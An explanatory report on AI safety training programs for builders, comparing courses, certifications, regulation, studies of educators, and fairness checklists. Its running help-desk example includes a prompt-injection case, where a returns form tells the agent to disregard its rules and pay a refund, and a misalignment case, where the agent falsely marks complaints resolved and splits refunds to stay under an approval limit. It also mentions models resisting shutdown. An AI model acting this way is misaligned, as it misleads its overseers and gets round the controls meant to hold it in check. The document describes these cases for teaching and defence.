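# How training programs for AI builders shape what counts as safety in deployment

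## The training programs and the meanings of "safety" in them

Training programs in AI safety and responsible AI teach builders how to keep AI products from doing harm. Builders are the engineers, product managers, designers and consultants who design, develop, configure or deploy those products at work. Technology companies run many of the programs for their own staff, customers and the consulting firms that install their software. Professional associations and research groups run others. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, reliability, safety and accountability, and much safety teaching uses that name.

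A few years ago companies looked mainly to specialists for this work. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed fourteen people who held such jobs. They sorted the jobs into seven occupations, from engineer to policy analyst, and noted that often only large technology companies could afford to fill them. Smaller firms used openly available material or hired consultants. The programs of 2026 reach well beyond specialists, to people who mainly build other things and handle safety as one part of the job. Many of them may well first encounter a definition of safety in a course or an exam.

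### Four kinds of program

The most accessible training programs are open online courses. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI for Developers*, on the learning platform Coursera, includes a course on privacy and safety that takes about five hours. One module covers privacy in eight videos and another covers safety in seven, with an assignment in each. The course aims only to teach learners to define AI safety, list the main considerations in implementing it and describe some techniques. Google intends it for developers, machine-learning engineers and data scientists with some programming experience, and teaches the techniques using its own cloud products and open-source tools. Those who finish get a certificate they can post on LinkedIn, which is probably why many of them enrol.

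In-house training is for employees and is often mandatory. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports that 99% of employees have completed the latest edition of Trust Code, the company's broadest course. Trust Code covers standards of business conduct as a whole, with responsible AI as a prominent topic, so the 99% is not a completion rate for a responsible-AI course. More specialised training reaches fewer people. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on threat modelling for AI agents, which means working out in advance how an attacker or a fault could make an agent cause harm. In 2026 Microsoft also introduced learning paths for different roles. Alongside the training, it has an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and a system of checks. It reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, so an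 engineer's work is likely to be checked even if the engineer forgets the training.

Certification depends on passing an exam rather than on attendance. In a proctored exam, candidates prove their identity and work under supervision. Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* (2026) describes credentials for general project staff, for developers, and for system architects at two levels. The testing company Pearson delivers the exams, which are open to members of Anthropic's partner network, largely consulting and engineering firms that install the company's Claude models for clients. These firms have a clear incentive to certify staff, because reaching the network's top tier requires 1,000 certified practitioners, along with 100 customers across three regions and 15 public endorsements. Anthropic reports that partner firms also prioritize certification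 when they hire. The IAPP, an association best known for its privacy credentials, offers an alternative that isn't tied to any vendor's products. Its *Certification* page describes the AI Governance Professional (AIGP), a credential for people in any industry who have to understand and carry out AI governance.

Hackathons are short contests in which teams make something and submit it to judges. Apart Research, an AI safety group, held one for Africa, Asia and Latin America on 19–21 June 2026, and the invitation in its *Global South AI Safety Hackathon Lusaka* welcomed people new to the subject. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages, and they submitted 216. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) is an organiser's account of one of the 17 host sites. Thirty-three people came on the first day and 25 submitted a report, most of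 them with no earlier experience of safety research. Many seem to have wanted a way into the field. Gelves reports that 14 of the 16 people who answered a survey were now trying to move into AI safety work, but advises readers to treat the number with caution. That is sensible, since fewer than half of those who came answered, and people may not act on intentions they express at the end of an exciting weekend.

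### What "safety" refers to

"Safety" covers at least five different concerns in these programs, and a single product can show how they differ. Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent on its help desk. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds up to a set amount without human approval.

Many people would first take "safety" to mean preventing harmful content. For example, a customer complaining about a late parcel might mention suicide, and the agent might reply with details of a method. Builders try to prevent this with standing instructions to the model and with classifiers, which are separate programs that screen messages for dangerous material. Microsoft uses both in its consumer products, and adds age limits and parental controls for younger users.

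Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return a coat, and the agent tells her 60 days when the shop allows 30. No content filter would catch this error. It is a failure of reliability, meaning that the product does not do its job consistently. Developers can address it by testing the product on realistic cases before release and again after each change, which is roughly what OpenAI's 70-minute course on evaluating applications covers. A wrong answer about a coat is perhaps a matter of quality more than of safety, but if the retailer sells medicines, the same kind of mistake about a dose could injure someone.

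An agent can be accurate on average and still treat some customers worse than others. If a retailer's agent marks refund requests in imperfect English as likely fraud more often than other requests, the retailer has a fairness problem. Nobody can see this from a single conversation, because each refusal may look reasonable by itself. Somebody has to compare outcomes across groups of customers, which requires data about them that a help desk may not have.

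Security deals with deliberate attacks. For example, a fraudster might type a sentence into the returns form telling the agent to disregard its rules and pay a full refund, and the agent pays. This is prompt injection, an attack in which text that the model reads overrides its builders' instructions. The sentence need not be offensive, so a builder who has learned only to screen for harmful content would probably miss it. Part of the defence lies outside the model, in limits on how much money the agent can pay out and checks before it does.

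The last concern is misalignment, where a model pursues or does something that its developers and users did not intend. If the retailer tunes the agent to close as many complaints as possible, the agent might start marking complaints as resolved when they are not, or split one large refund into several small ones to stay under the approval limit. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it is carrying out its steps competently, which distinguishes this from ordinary unreliability. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a wrongly closed complaint looks much the same in the log whether the agent misread the message or found a shortcut. At a help desk, the result is some angry customers. With more capable systems, the concern extends to loss of control, a risk that Microsoft has added to its governance framework for the most advanced models.

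The organisations that run the programs include different things under "safety". Google's course covers privacy in its own module, outside safety. The principles on the web page for Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* pair safety with reliability, and list fairness separately from "privacy and security". Apart Research labelled its event AI safety and accepted work on technical safety, security, responsible AI and governance, including a track on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's announcement of its certifications does not use the word; the closest terms are "governance" and "evaluation", which belong to the advanced architect's exam. Two builders who have both had training in this area can therefore test the retailer's agent for quite different things.

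### How many people, and trained in what

By July 2026, Anthropic had certified more than 36,000 consultants at over 1,300 organisations since March, and more than 400,000 people had completed training that year through its free academy for partners. Three of the four credentials were new that month, so most of the 36,000 had presumably passed the fourth, the foundation exam for architects. Ten big firms have committed to about 200,000 certifications in total, including 50,000 from Accenture. A later CRN headline, *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion*, suggests fast growth, but one person can hold several certifications, so the figure may not be a count of people.

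Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive for applications, committed the company to certifying 10 million Americans by 2030. The certificates are meant to show employers that a candidate is fluent in AI, and OpenAI planned a jobs platform to match candidates with employers. In *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, Simo (2025) conceded that retraining programs have not always led to better jobs or wages.

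Most of those 10 million people will probably not be builders. The first courses, which OpenAI launched in December 2025, taught workers and schoolteachers to use AI tools, and early partners included Walmart and the farm-machinery maker John Deere (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's free Academy has separate courses for using AI and for building with it. "Apply AI at work" lists three courses on writing prompts, reviewing outputs and delegating tasks with human oversight. "Build with AI" lists eight, totaling about ten hours, on topics such as testing an application and giving agents controlled tools. Learners who score 80% on a short test earn a badge, which OpenAI distinguishes from a certification.

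The two groups have different powers over the same product. At the retailer, a clerk who has learned to review AI output can catch the wrong return date before it reaches the customer. The engineer decides whether a clerk sees the reply first and how much the agent can refund without approval. Totals that combine the two groups give little idea of how many builders have studied safety in any of its senses.

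### What pushes firms to train

Hiring and partner status are commercial reasons to train people. The European Union adds a legal one. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places a duty concerning "AI literacy" on providers, who develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and on deployers, who use them in their work, so it covers both the retailer and the company that sold it the agent. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

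The EU softened this duty in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke compares the old and new texts in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The original article required firms to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf. Firms must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any specific level in any individual. They must still take account of what their people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator.

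National market surveillance authorities enforce the article, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* page. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* says that firms don't need a certificate, a standard course or a dedicated AI officer. It recommends that they record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who took part, and warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if harm results. Firms can therefore choose how to train their staff, but a course with an attendance list is easier to show a regulator than informal training from an experienced colleague.

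Two voluntary frameworks probably influence what firms teach more than whether they teach. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the retailer, that would mean deciding who answers for the agent, listing the ways it could fail, testing for those failures, and fixing or limiting the ones found. Microsoft organises its risk work under the same four headings. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. *What is AIGP*, from the exam-preparation company Training Camp, lists both frameworks and the EU AI Act among the subjects that the IAPP's professional credential covers.

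## How safety courses are made and what they contain

Many of the people who write safety courses for builders do it alongside another job. In *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people who had made responsible AI (RAI) courses or other learning material for working builders, whom they call RAI educators. Three were curriculum leads, three were technical writers, and most of the others were researchers, program managers or engineers. One described how colleagues started turning to them for answers. Madaio and colleagues also interviewed 16 practitioners, for a total of 40 people at 16 organisations. Interviews lasted about an hour, and each educator was asked to describe one course or resource in detail, including its audience, its content and how it assessed learners.

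### From audience to assessment

Engineers are a common audience, and educators choose material that will feel familiar to them. Some taught with computational notebooks, which mix explanation with code the learner can run. One presented fairness "as an optimization problem", in which an engineer adjusts a system to maximize or minimize some number. Courses for other staff often took a technical approach too. Many interviewees thought that learners had to know how AI works before they could learn about using it responsibly, even if they would never write code.

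Employers want short courses that large numbers of staff can take. One educator's first requirement was that an exercise be "lightweight", meaning that it needed little preparation and took no more than an hour. Another talked of reducing a rich subject to a five-minute video so that people could absorb it and get on with their jobs. Money and staff were also short. Some companies moved the teams that made training into other departments or laid people off, and one person felt that making educational material was no longer part of the job.

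These pressures favour self-study. Many educators would have preferred to teach small groups live, because people turn up, ask questions and hear about the instructor's experience. They found live teaching especially useful for sociotechnical topics, which concern the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself. An instructor can ask a group why it matters if a help-desk agent treats some customers worse than others, and respond to their answers. But one educator said that "self-study scales, that's the main asset of it". A company that taught 10,000 engineers in groups of eight, for two hours each, would have to run 1,250 sessions and pay for 2,500 hours of instruction, whereas it could record a video once.

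Without an instructor, software usually has to do the marking. It can mark multiple-choice questions and notebooks that compare a learner's code with a hidden answer. Reflective writing or a group discussion would reveal more about how somebody thinks through a difficult case, but a person has to mark them. Some educators were also unsure how to mark such work, because they had trained in computer science. Some relied on anecdotes and testimonials from learners to judge whether a course had worked. These choices are all sensible given the constraints, but they push courses towards subjects that have a right answer.

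### Measurement and procedure

Madaio and colleagues describe two main ways courses present the subject. One, the computational orientation, treats responsible AI as something to measure and fix in code. One of the most common lessons is to compare a model's performance across groups of people. Suppose the online retailer wants to know whether its help-desk agent treats customers equally. It collects 400 refund requests known to be valid, half from customers who write fluent English and half from customers who don't. The agent approves 190 of the 200 fluent requests and 160 of the other 200. The true positive rate, here the share of valid requests that the agent approves, is 95% for fluent writers and 80% for the rest. One educator cited this kind of rate as an example of something easy to assess, because the marker only has to check the code.

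The retailer might never find the problem without this calculation, but setting it up took a lot of judgement. Somebody had to suspect that language mattered, decide how to sort customers by it and establish which requests were valid. Somebody also has to decide whether a gap of 15 percentage points is tolerable, and how much a wrongly refused refund harms the customer. An educator similarly said that practitioners choosing which groups to compare have to ask who holds privilege in a particular community. Even the measurements were hard to teach in courses that avoided such questions.

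An exercise on gender bias shows the appeal of the computational approach and the worry about it. The exercise concerns word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Because a computer learns these numbers from human writing, the vector for "nurse" may lean towards "she" and away from "he". A standard remedy is to find the direction that runs from "he" to "she" and remove it from words that ought to be neutral. If *w* is the vector for "nurse" and *g* is a vector of length one in the gender direction, the corrected vector is

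*w′* = *w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*

One educator had learners re-implement a research paper on removing gender bias from word embeddings. If *w* is the vector for "nurse" and *g* is the gender direction, *w* · *g* measures how far "nurse" leans towards "she". The correction replaces *w* with a vector *w′* for which *w′* · *g* = 0, and a notebook can check that automatically. The educator worried that learners would come away thinking "we can solve gender bias by just doing some linear algebra".

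The worry is reasonable, because a recruitment program could use the corrected vectors and still rank women lower, for example by penalising career breaks. The equation also doesn't cover who chose the ranking criteria or how an applicant can appeal. But the same educator defended the exercise, saying that without this kind of training people "probably wouldn't even care about it at all".

 

An educator who has an hour with engineers may have to choose between a narrow exercise and no exercise. Engineers who have seen bias in a vector may start to look for it elsewhere, but this is a guess, since the study did not follow learners after their courses.

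Some people who face no pressure from an employer to save time also defend measurement. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), which introduces a university course, presents measurement as one of the course's two main themes, arguing that AI researchers can usually improve on an objective once they can measure it. The post adds that safety is often harder to measure than other objectives because it can involve worst-case behaviour and interactions among many people and AI systems. At the retailer, an average over 400 refund requests would give little warning of the one fraudulent message that persuades the agent to pay.

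In the procedural orientation, responsible AI means following a company's process or using a toolkit of packaged guidance, worksheets or software. One educator compared it to the daily stand-up, a short meeting where a software team reports progress. The aim is to complete the process, however many problems it turns up. Other educators taught their company's principles. At one company, employees said they knew it had AI principles but could not name any, so an educator made games and challenges to help people learn them.

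Educators had good reasons for teaching procedure. One wanted people to learn what fairness and transparency mean and how to put them into practice. Another argued that staff experience a company's values mainly through its practices. If an engineer at the retailer learns that any agent that can pay out money needs a security review, she knows what to do next. But she learns only what the people who designed the process thought of. If the review form has no question about customers who write imperfect English, a course on completing the form probably won't mention them either. One educator called corporate training on principles a "very weird sanitized version of ethics", but was ambivalent, because companies build these products and need their developers to share some values.

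Learners themselves often ask for procedures. One educator said learners knew their company had a review process and just wanted clear instructions for meeting its requirements. Educators hesitated to give these, because the right answer depends on the product, its users and how much risk the company will accept. They also feared encouraging box-ticking. The learners' request is understandable, since advice to think critically doesn't much help someone with a product to release. Many practitioners wanted case studies from their own field, which would be more definite than general advice but less rigid than a checklist.

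The 40 people in this study are not a representative sample of the industry. Thirty-five were in the United States, the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, and all the practitioners had already done some responsible-AI work. All seven authors were researchers at a large technology company at the time, and several had made this kind of training. They knew the work well, but their background may have affected whom they recruited and how they interpreted the answers. They did not analyse the courses themselves, partly because they could not get access to them. The study is therefore good evidence of the pressures educators feel, but weaker evidence of how common each orientation is.

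### Learning from colleagues

Courses are only one way builders learn about responsible AI. Most of the people Madaio and colleagues interviewed had learned on the job, and many had taught themselves from books, research papers, social media and internal guides. This learning was haphazard, and a new employee might search the company's files for "fairness" and miss everything filed under "responsible AI". People also learned from one another in team chats and reading groups, and some learned from users, such as clinicians trying out a new product.

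Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025), in *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, examined this kind of learning in workshops with 21 responsible AI educators from industry. They found that colleagues learn from each other as they think through a product's possible effects and work out together how to put a principle into practice. They also found a significant gap between these processes and how the subject is currently taught. The gap might matter at the retailer, where a fraud analyst knows which phrases make a refund request look suspicious, and a help-desk manager may know that customers with limited English often use those phrases innocently. A general course would contain neither fact, but the two colleagues could discover the problem in a ten-minute conversation.

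Two of the three authors had also worked on the 2024 interviews, so the studies are not fully independent. Both rely heavily on educators, who have some reason to value teaching that involves people. Other researchers share their view. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, cites 16 papers that call for more support for learning on the job, although a call for support is not evidence that it works. But Madaio and colleagues warn that people who learn only from mentors with similar values may reproduce the way the industry already works. A company can bring discussion into a course, but it then needs people to lead the discussion. Meta took this approach in the case-study workshops described in *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners* (Stoyanovich, Kreis de Paula and colleagues, 2025).

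### What published courses contain

*A UK perspective on responsible education for responsible AI* (Klyshbekova, Reyes Cruz and colleagues, 2025) examines the courses themselves, whereas interviews show only what educators intended. Between March and July 2024, the researchers searched Google for responsible-AI training aimed at people in the UK and sorted 211 resources by provider, price, audience and format. Universities supplied 55% of the resources, and about half of the 211 charged a fee. The researchers and their collaborators then evaluated 47 free online resources in depth. Most of these came from providers other than universities, and the researchers regard such material as the main way working people learn the subject.

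Of the 47 resources, 83% gave no clear definition of responsible AI. This may be partly excusable, because the researchers themselves describe the term as contested, and a Google course in the sample openly told learners that no universal definition exists. More worryingly, only 34% stated learning outcomes, meaning what a learner should know or be able to do by the end. Without them, an employer has little basis for judging whether a course worked. One reviewer had this difficulty with an Alan Turing Institute course for clinicians, which did not make clear what they should do differently afterwards.

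Only 28% of the resources clearly engaged with a specific context, such as an industry, place or use of AI. A Microsoft module from 2023, for example, presented the company's principles without applying them to any specific field. Builders at the retailer could learn from such a module that AI should treat people fairly but not think to compare refunds across groups of customers.

The reviewers also rated 29 of the 47 resources low for active learning, describing one as just a text and five videos. The only resource rated high included a two-hour practical on fairness in machine learning, with hands-on tools. This practical sounds much like the computational teaching that made some educators uneasy. Critics of technical courses should take seriously the possibility that a narrow exercise may well engage learners better than a broad text about society.

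The reviewers judged that 43% of the resources served a private interest. One reviewer could not tell whether the Microsoft module was a course or a sales pitch, because each topic came with a box explaining how well Microsoft handled it. A company can promote its products and still teach something true, so the greater danger is what it has reason to omit. *Four things to look for when choosing your next Responsible AI training* (Abbott, Aicardi and colleagues), a guide from the same project, warns that a company with heavy investments in large language models may not teach people when not to use one. The retailer could benefit from that lesson, since an ordinary web page can state the return period more reliably than an agent can.

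Eighteen of the 21 people in the main review workshops were academics, and the other three came from civil society. The researchers encouraged them to use critical pedagogy, an approach to education that looks for power relations in what people teach and how. Reviewers with that brief were likely to notice corporate interests, and engineers might have rated the same courses differently. Participants divided the resources among themselves, and the paper gives no measure of agreement between reviewers. The in-depth evaluation also left out degree programmes and paid courses because of access restrictions, so it did not cover much of the universities' own teaching. RAI UK, which funded the research, uses four criteria from the study to review training resources, according to the organisation's *Landscape Analysis of Responsible AI Educational Resources*.

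*Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues, 2026) examined the advertised curricula of 36 programs that teach AI for health care at 21 U.S. universities. Ethics appeared in 29 of them (80.6%). Only eight (22.2%) covered data provenance, which the paper defines as the conditions that produce health data and the limits those conditions place on a model. None covered sustainability, meaning AI's environmental impact or its use of energy and computing power.

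Data provenance matters because the choice of data can make a model faulty before anyone writes its code. The researchers cite an algorithm that guided care for millions of patients and underestimated the needs of Black patients. Its designers trained it to predict the cost of care, as a stand-in for illness. Patients with poor access to care cost less to treat, however sick they are, so the algorithm rated them as healthier. A general lesson on fairness might not lead a builder to find this flaw, because she would have to ask how the cost figures came about. Of the 29 programs that covered ethics, 22 did not meet the researchers' standard for teaching people to ask such questions.

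Part of the difference between ethics and provenance comes from how the researchers counted. They counted a program as teaching ethics if it publicly mentioned ethics, fairness, bias, privacy or regulatory compliance, but required explicit evidence of particular content for provenance. Even their broadest definition of provenance raised the figure only to 30.6%. The researchers suggest that the true gaps are probably larger, because marketing tends to overstate socially valued topics. This argument is more convincing for ethics than for provenance, which a lecturer could easily teach without advertising it.

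Instructors' backgrounds are one possible explanation for the gap. Of 92 named instructors in the study, 76.1% came from computational disciplines and only three from the social sciences or humanities. This fits what the RAI educators said about the difficulty of teaching outside their own training, although a survey of web pages can't show that instructors' backgrounds caused the gap. Some programs do teach provenance. In one MIT course, students work with intensive-care clinicians to understand how data got into a medical record. Most of the 36 programs lead to academic qualifications or credit, unlike the short courses that builders take at work, but none of the six executive and professional programs in the sample covered provenance.

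### Two syllabuses compared

Two courses with "safety" in the title can prepare people for quite different work. Google Cloud, a vendor, offers a five-hour course on privacy and safety that developers take alone. *Technical AI Safety* comes from the AI safety research community and is run by BlueDot Impact, a philanthropically funded organisation that offers free courses on advanced AI and its risks. Participants spend 30 hours on it, over six days or six weeks. For each unit, they read and write alone for two to three hours, then discuss the material online for two hours in a group of about eight, led by an expert.

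| Subject | Google Cloud | BlueDot Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to be safe | Instruction fine-tuning; human feedback | Filtering training data; human feedback and its limits; methods for complex tasks |
| Testing | Safety evaluation | Whether a model will do the harm it is capable of; how AI companies test |
| Limiting harm in use | Harms prevention; safety features in Google's products | Input and output filters; controlling a model that may be untrustworthy |
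| How models work inside | No lesson listed | Interpretability, in theory and practice |
| Privacy and system security | A full module, with a lab | No lesson listed |
| Catastrophic threats | No lesson listed | Coups, pandemics, collapse of infrastructure, gradual loss of human influence |
| Learner's work | Two labs and two quizzes | Written exercises, discussion and a one-page document |

The courses overlap most on training, but they treat it differently. Both include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train a second model to predict their preferences, then adjust the original model to score well on those predictions. Google lists RLHF as a way of training a model for safety. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* puts it under the heading "RLHF and its limits" and assigns an article on its problems. One basic problem is that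 people can reward an answer that merely looks right. A developer adapting an existing model may mainly need to know what RLHF does, but anyone hoping to improve the method needs to know where it fails.

The courses differ more in their coverage of testing. Google has one lesson called "Safety Evaluation". BlueDot allots an hour and 40 minutes to its introduction to evaluations, and offers further one-hour options on how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta test their models. The reading for BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* includes an article on whether models that resist being shut down are trying to preserve themselves or have received ambiguous instructions. Participants therefore encounter a disagreement about what the evidence means, which would be hard to cover in a multiple-choice quiz. On a page also titled *Technical AI Safety*, a participant who took the course in 2025 writes that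 the topics studied included why current benchmarks are insufficient and how to design tests of worst-case behaviour.

For the vendors, a safety problem is mainly harmful output from a product. A Microsoft module for developers who use Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, states that its aim is to reduce the risk that an application generates harmful content. Microsoft's *Plan a responsible generative AI solution* sets out four stages. Developers identify potential harms, measure how often they appear in the outputs, mitigate them at several layers of the product, and then operate the product according to a deployment plan. This useful process would lead a developer at the retailer to list what the agent might say to a distressed customer, test it with a range of messages, add a filter and arrange for somebody to monitor it after launch.

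BlueDot Impact's course covers dangers from the model itself and from people who use a powerful model to do enormous damage. The reading for *Unit 5* includes input and output filtering, which the vendors also teach, but it also covers AI control. Researchers in AI control assume that a model might be working against its developers and look for ways to use it safely anyway. The same unit has readings on AI-enabled coups and on pandemics. A developer who had taken this course would be more likely to ask whether the retailer's agent was closing complaints that it had not resolved. But the outline has no lesson on whether an agent refuses refunds to some customers more often than to others. BlueDot appears to regard ethics as a subject for other courses. In a blog post about who a course is not for, it directs some readers to AI ethics courses at the London School of Economics and on Coursera.

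Courses also differ in what learners produce. In Google's safety module, learners take a quiz and complete a lab on adding safeguards to an application that uses Gemini, Google's AI model. Google Cloud says its skill badges validate practical knowledge of specific products. In Microsoft's *Operationalize AI responsibly with Azure AI Foundry*, learners also complete a project by following step-by-step instructions. These exercises are narrow, but developers who complete them have configured a real safeguard and can do it again at work.

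BlueDot asks for more writing and more independent thought. The course outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* includes a 50-minute exercise called "Break the kill chain". A kill chain is the series of steps an attacker must complete, so the exercise presumably involves finding a step where the threat can be stopped. In the last unit, participants choose a focus and write a "1-pager", for which the outline allows an hour. Those who continue to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* submit their own project, and the outline includes evaluation criteria for it. By contrast, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group run by students at MIT, assigns no work outside its weekly meetings.

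BlueDot teaches in small groups, with live discussion and an expert to answer questions, which is close to what many RAI educators wanted. It can do this partly because donors fund it and no employer is pressing it to train a whole workforce quickly. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022, a small fraction of the number who completed training through Anthropic's partner academy in roughly half of 2026.

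BlueDot also has interests. It says it runs a talent pipeline, introduces promising participants to employers, and presents the course to engineers as a way to move from industry into safety research. An engineer who stays at the retailer would learn a lot about how models can fail, but the course outline has no lesson on setting a refund limit or deciding when to transfer a customer to a human.

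## Checklists and toolkits

A builder may take a safety course months before she has to make a safety decision, and by then she may have forgotten much of it. Checklists and toolkits give her guidance while she works. A checklist lists what a team should do or discuss at certain points in a project, and a toolkit may include one.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, which reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025, reports a steady rise in the adoption of checklists and toolkits. In the early studies, researchers often had to introduce participants to the tools, but in studies published after 2023, many practitioners described fairness tests that were already established at their companies.

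### The six stages of one checklist

The *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio and colleagues divides a project into six stages and links each to meetings many teams already hold.

| Stage | When to use it | Example of an item | What the online retailer might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envision | Meetings to plan or approve a product | Consider whether the system should exist, and whether it should use AI | Compare the help-desk agent with an ordinary returns form |
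| Define | Specification and design reviews | Set fairness criteria and acceptable deviations from them | Limit the gap in refund approvals between groups of customers |
| Prototype | Code reviews; decisions on whether to go ahead | Test with diverse users and break down the results by group | Ask customers with limited English to try the agent |
| Build | Code reviews; reviews before release | Assess the production system against the same criteria | Repeat the refund test on the version customers will use |
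| Launch | Final review before release | Establish how to handle complaints and when to shut the system down | Decide who can switch off automatic refunds |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews | Monitor the criteria and look for unexpected groups of users | Recheck approval rates after expanding to a new country |

Much of the list follows the same sequence. The team defines part of the system, looks for ways it could harm particular groups, asks other people for their views and revises it. If the team can't remove a harm, it should record why, make a contingency plan and consider abandoning the project or withdrawing the product. It should also record the system's limits, for example in a model card, a short standard document about a model.

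The checklist comes with a warning that completing it will not guarantee fairness, and that teams will probably need to add, change or remove items. It also covers only fairness, which is one meaning of "safety", so the retailer would need other guidance on prompt injection or on what the agent should say to a suicidal customer.

### One item at the retailer

One item in the Define stage calls for fairness criteria and acceptable levels of deviation from them. Suppose the retailer's team chooses the true positive rate, the share of valid refund requests that the agent approves. It accepts a gap of up to five percentage points between customers who write fluent English and those who don't. The agent's original rates of 95% and 80% are 15 points apart, which exceeds the limit. After developers improve the agent, they test it again, and it approves 190 of 200 valid requests from fluent writers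 (95%) and 182 of 200 from the others (91%). The gap is now four points, so the team ticks the item.

The tick is less secure than it looks, because the samples are small. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one sample to another, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 200) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured gap, from roughly −1 to 9 points. The test is therefore compatible with no gap at all, and also with a gap nearly twice the team's limit. Somebody has to decide whether to collect more data or go ahead.

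The five-point limit also needs a justification. If customers who write imperfect English send 10,000 valid requests a month, a four-point gap means 400 extra wrongful refusals. That might be tolerable if an employee reviews each refusal within a day, but not if the agent's decision is final. The developers may also have narrowed the gap by making the agent more lenient, which could let through more fraudulent claims. The true positive rate counts only valid requests, so it would not show that increase. A later stage of the checklist includes an instruction to consider trade-offs between criteria, but no method for settling them.

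The designers deliberately left out thresholds, partly because practitioners had warned them that teams would game any fixed number. A universal threshold would also make little sense, since a gap that is a nuisance when the retailer sells coats could be dangerous if it sells medicines. But teams must then make the hardest decision, where to set the limit, themselves, and a team in a hurry can choose whatever limit its product already meets.

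### Why builders want a checklist

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed their fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, a process they describe in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They interviewed 14 people while drafting a first version, then held 27 workshops in two rounds. Participants stuck notes beside items they wanted to change, and coloured dots beside those that would be especially easy or hard to carry out. In the second round they also discussed storyboards that showed a checklist working well or badly in a company.

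Most fairness work at these companies depended on individuals who happened to care about it. One participant felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no set point for raising concerns. Others worried that speaking up would harm their careers. Several wanted something like the "big red button" in software security, which would let people stop a release without getting a reputation as troublemakers. One said good intentions were not enough because "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes" when time is short.

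This is a strong argument for procedure. A junior engineer at the retailer might notice the gap in refund approvals and say nothing at a launch meeting where everyone else wants to ship. If the checklist has already put the gap on the agenda, somebody has to discuss it. The checklist can therefore help her even if she already knows everything on it. Participants had seen this happen with accessibility for people with disabilities. One said teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, but now these problems "definitely block shipping".

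Some participants were more suspicious. One thought that highly procedural processes lead to "really procedural understandings of fairness" and pointed out that companies often reward product managers for appearing to do the right thing, a problem close to what scholars call symbolic compliance. Another remembered people who completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed their software was secure. In response, the researchers avoided the yes-or-no questions common in earlier AI ethics checklists and used verbs such as "scrutinize", which make it harder, but not impossible, to tick a box without doing the work.

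Participants expected particular trouble with consulting the people a system affects and monitoring fairness after launch. Once a product was in use, their teams typically tracked measures such as revenue and speed but not fairness, even when they had tested for fairness beforehand. The researchers kept both tasks in the checklist, hoping to encourage companies to change. The study is good evidence of what builders want from a checklist, but it did not measure whether using one made any product fairer.

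### The user that toolkit designers have in mind

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examines the assumptions about users built into a wider range of tools. In May and June 2021, the researchers found 57 candidates by looking through recent research and running the Google searches a practitioner might run. They excluded 30, including classroom materials and tools that few people seemed to use, and chose the remaining 27 for variety. Each researcher read a third of these closely, noting how they described ethics, the people involved, the work required and the organisation where it would take place. The three then sorted the extracts into themes. Of the 27 toolkits, 16 came from technology companies and 11 included open-source code.

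Most of the toolkits targeted technical staff such as developers and data scientists, and the work they described was largely technical. A typical user would run statistical tests on a model, often in her usual programming software. The designers tended to assume that she could act on the results. Deon, a program that generates ethics checklists, is meant for developers who "have influence over how data science gets done". An engineer at the retailer may have no such influence if her manager has already promised a launch date.

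Wong and colleagues found a mismatch between the problems that toolkits name and the help they provide. Many describe fairness as a sociotechnical problem and urge teams to involve the people a system affects, but give little guidance on how to find those people or work with them. Microsoft's Harms Modeling toolkit, for example, advises teams to seek information from people who may experience harm, but the collaborators it lists for one of its exercises are all people who help to build the technology. A set of cards from the design firm IDEO encourages any team member to raise a "Pause flag" over a troubling feature, but only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, offered resources to help workers organise so that they have some power when they object.

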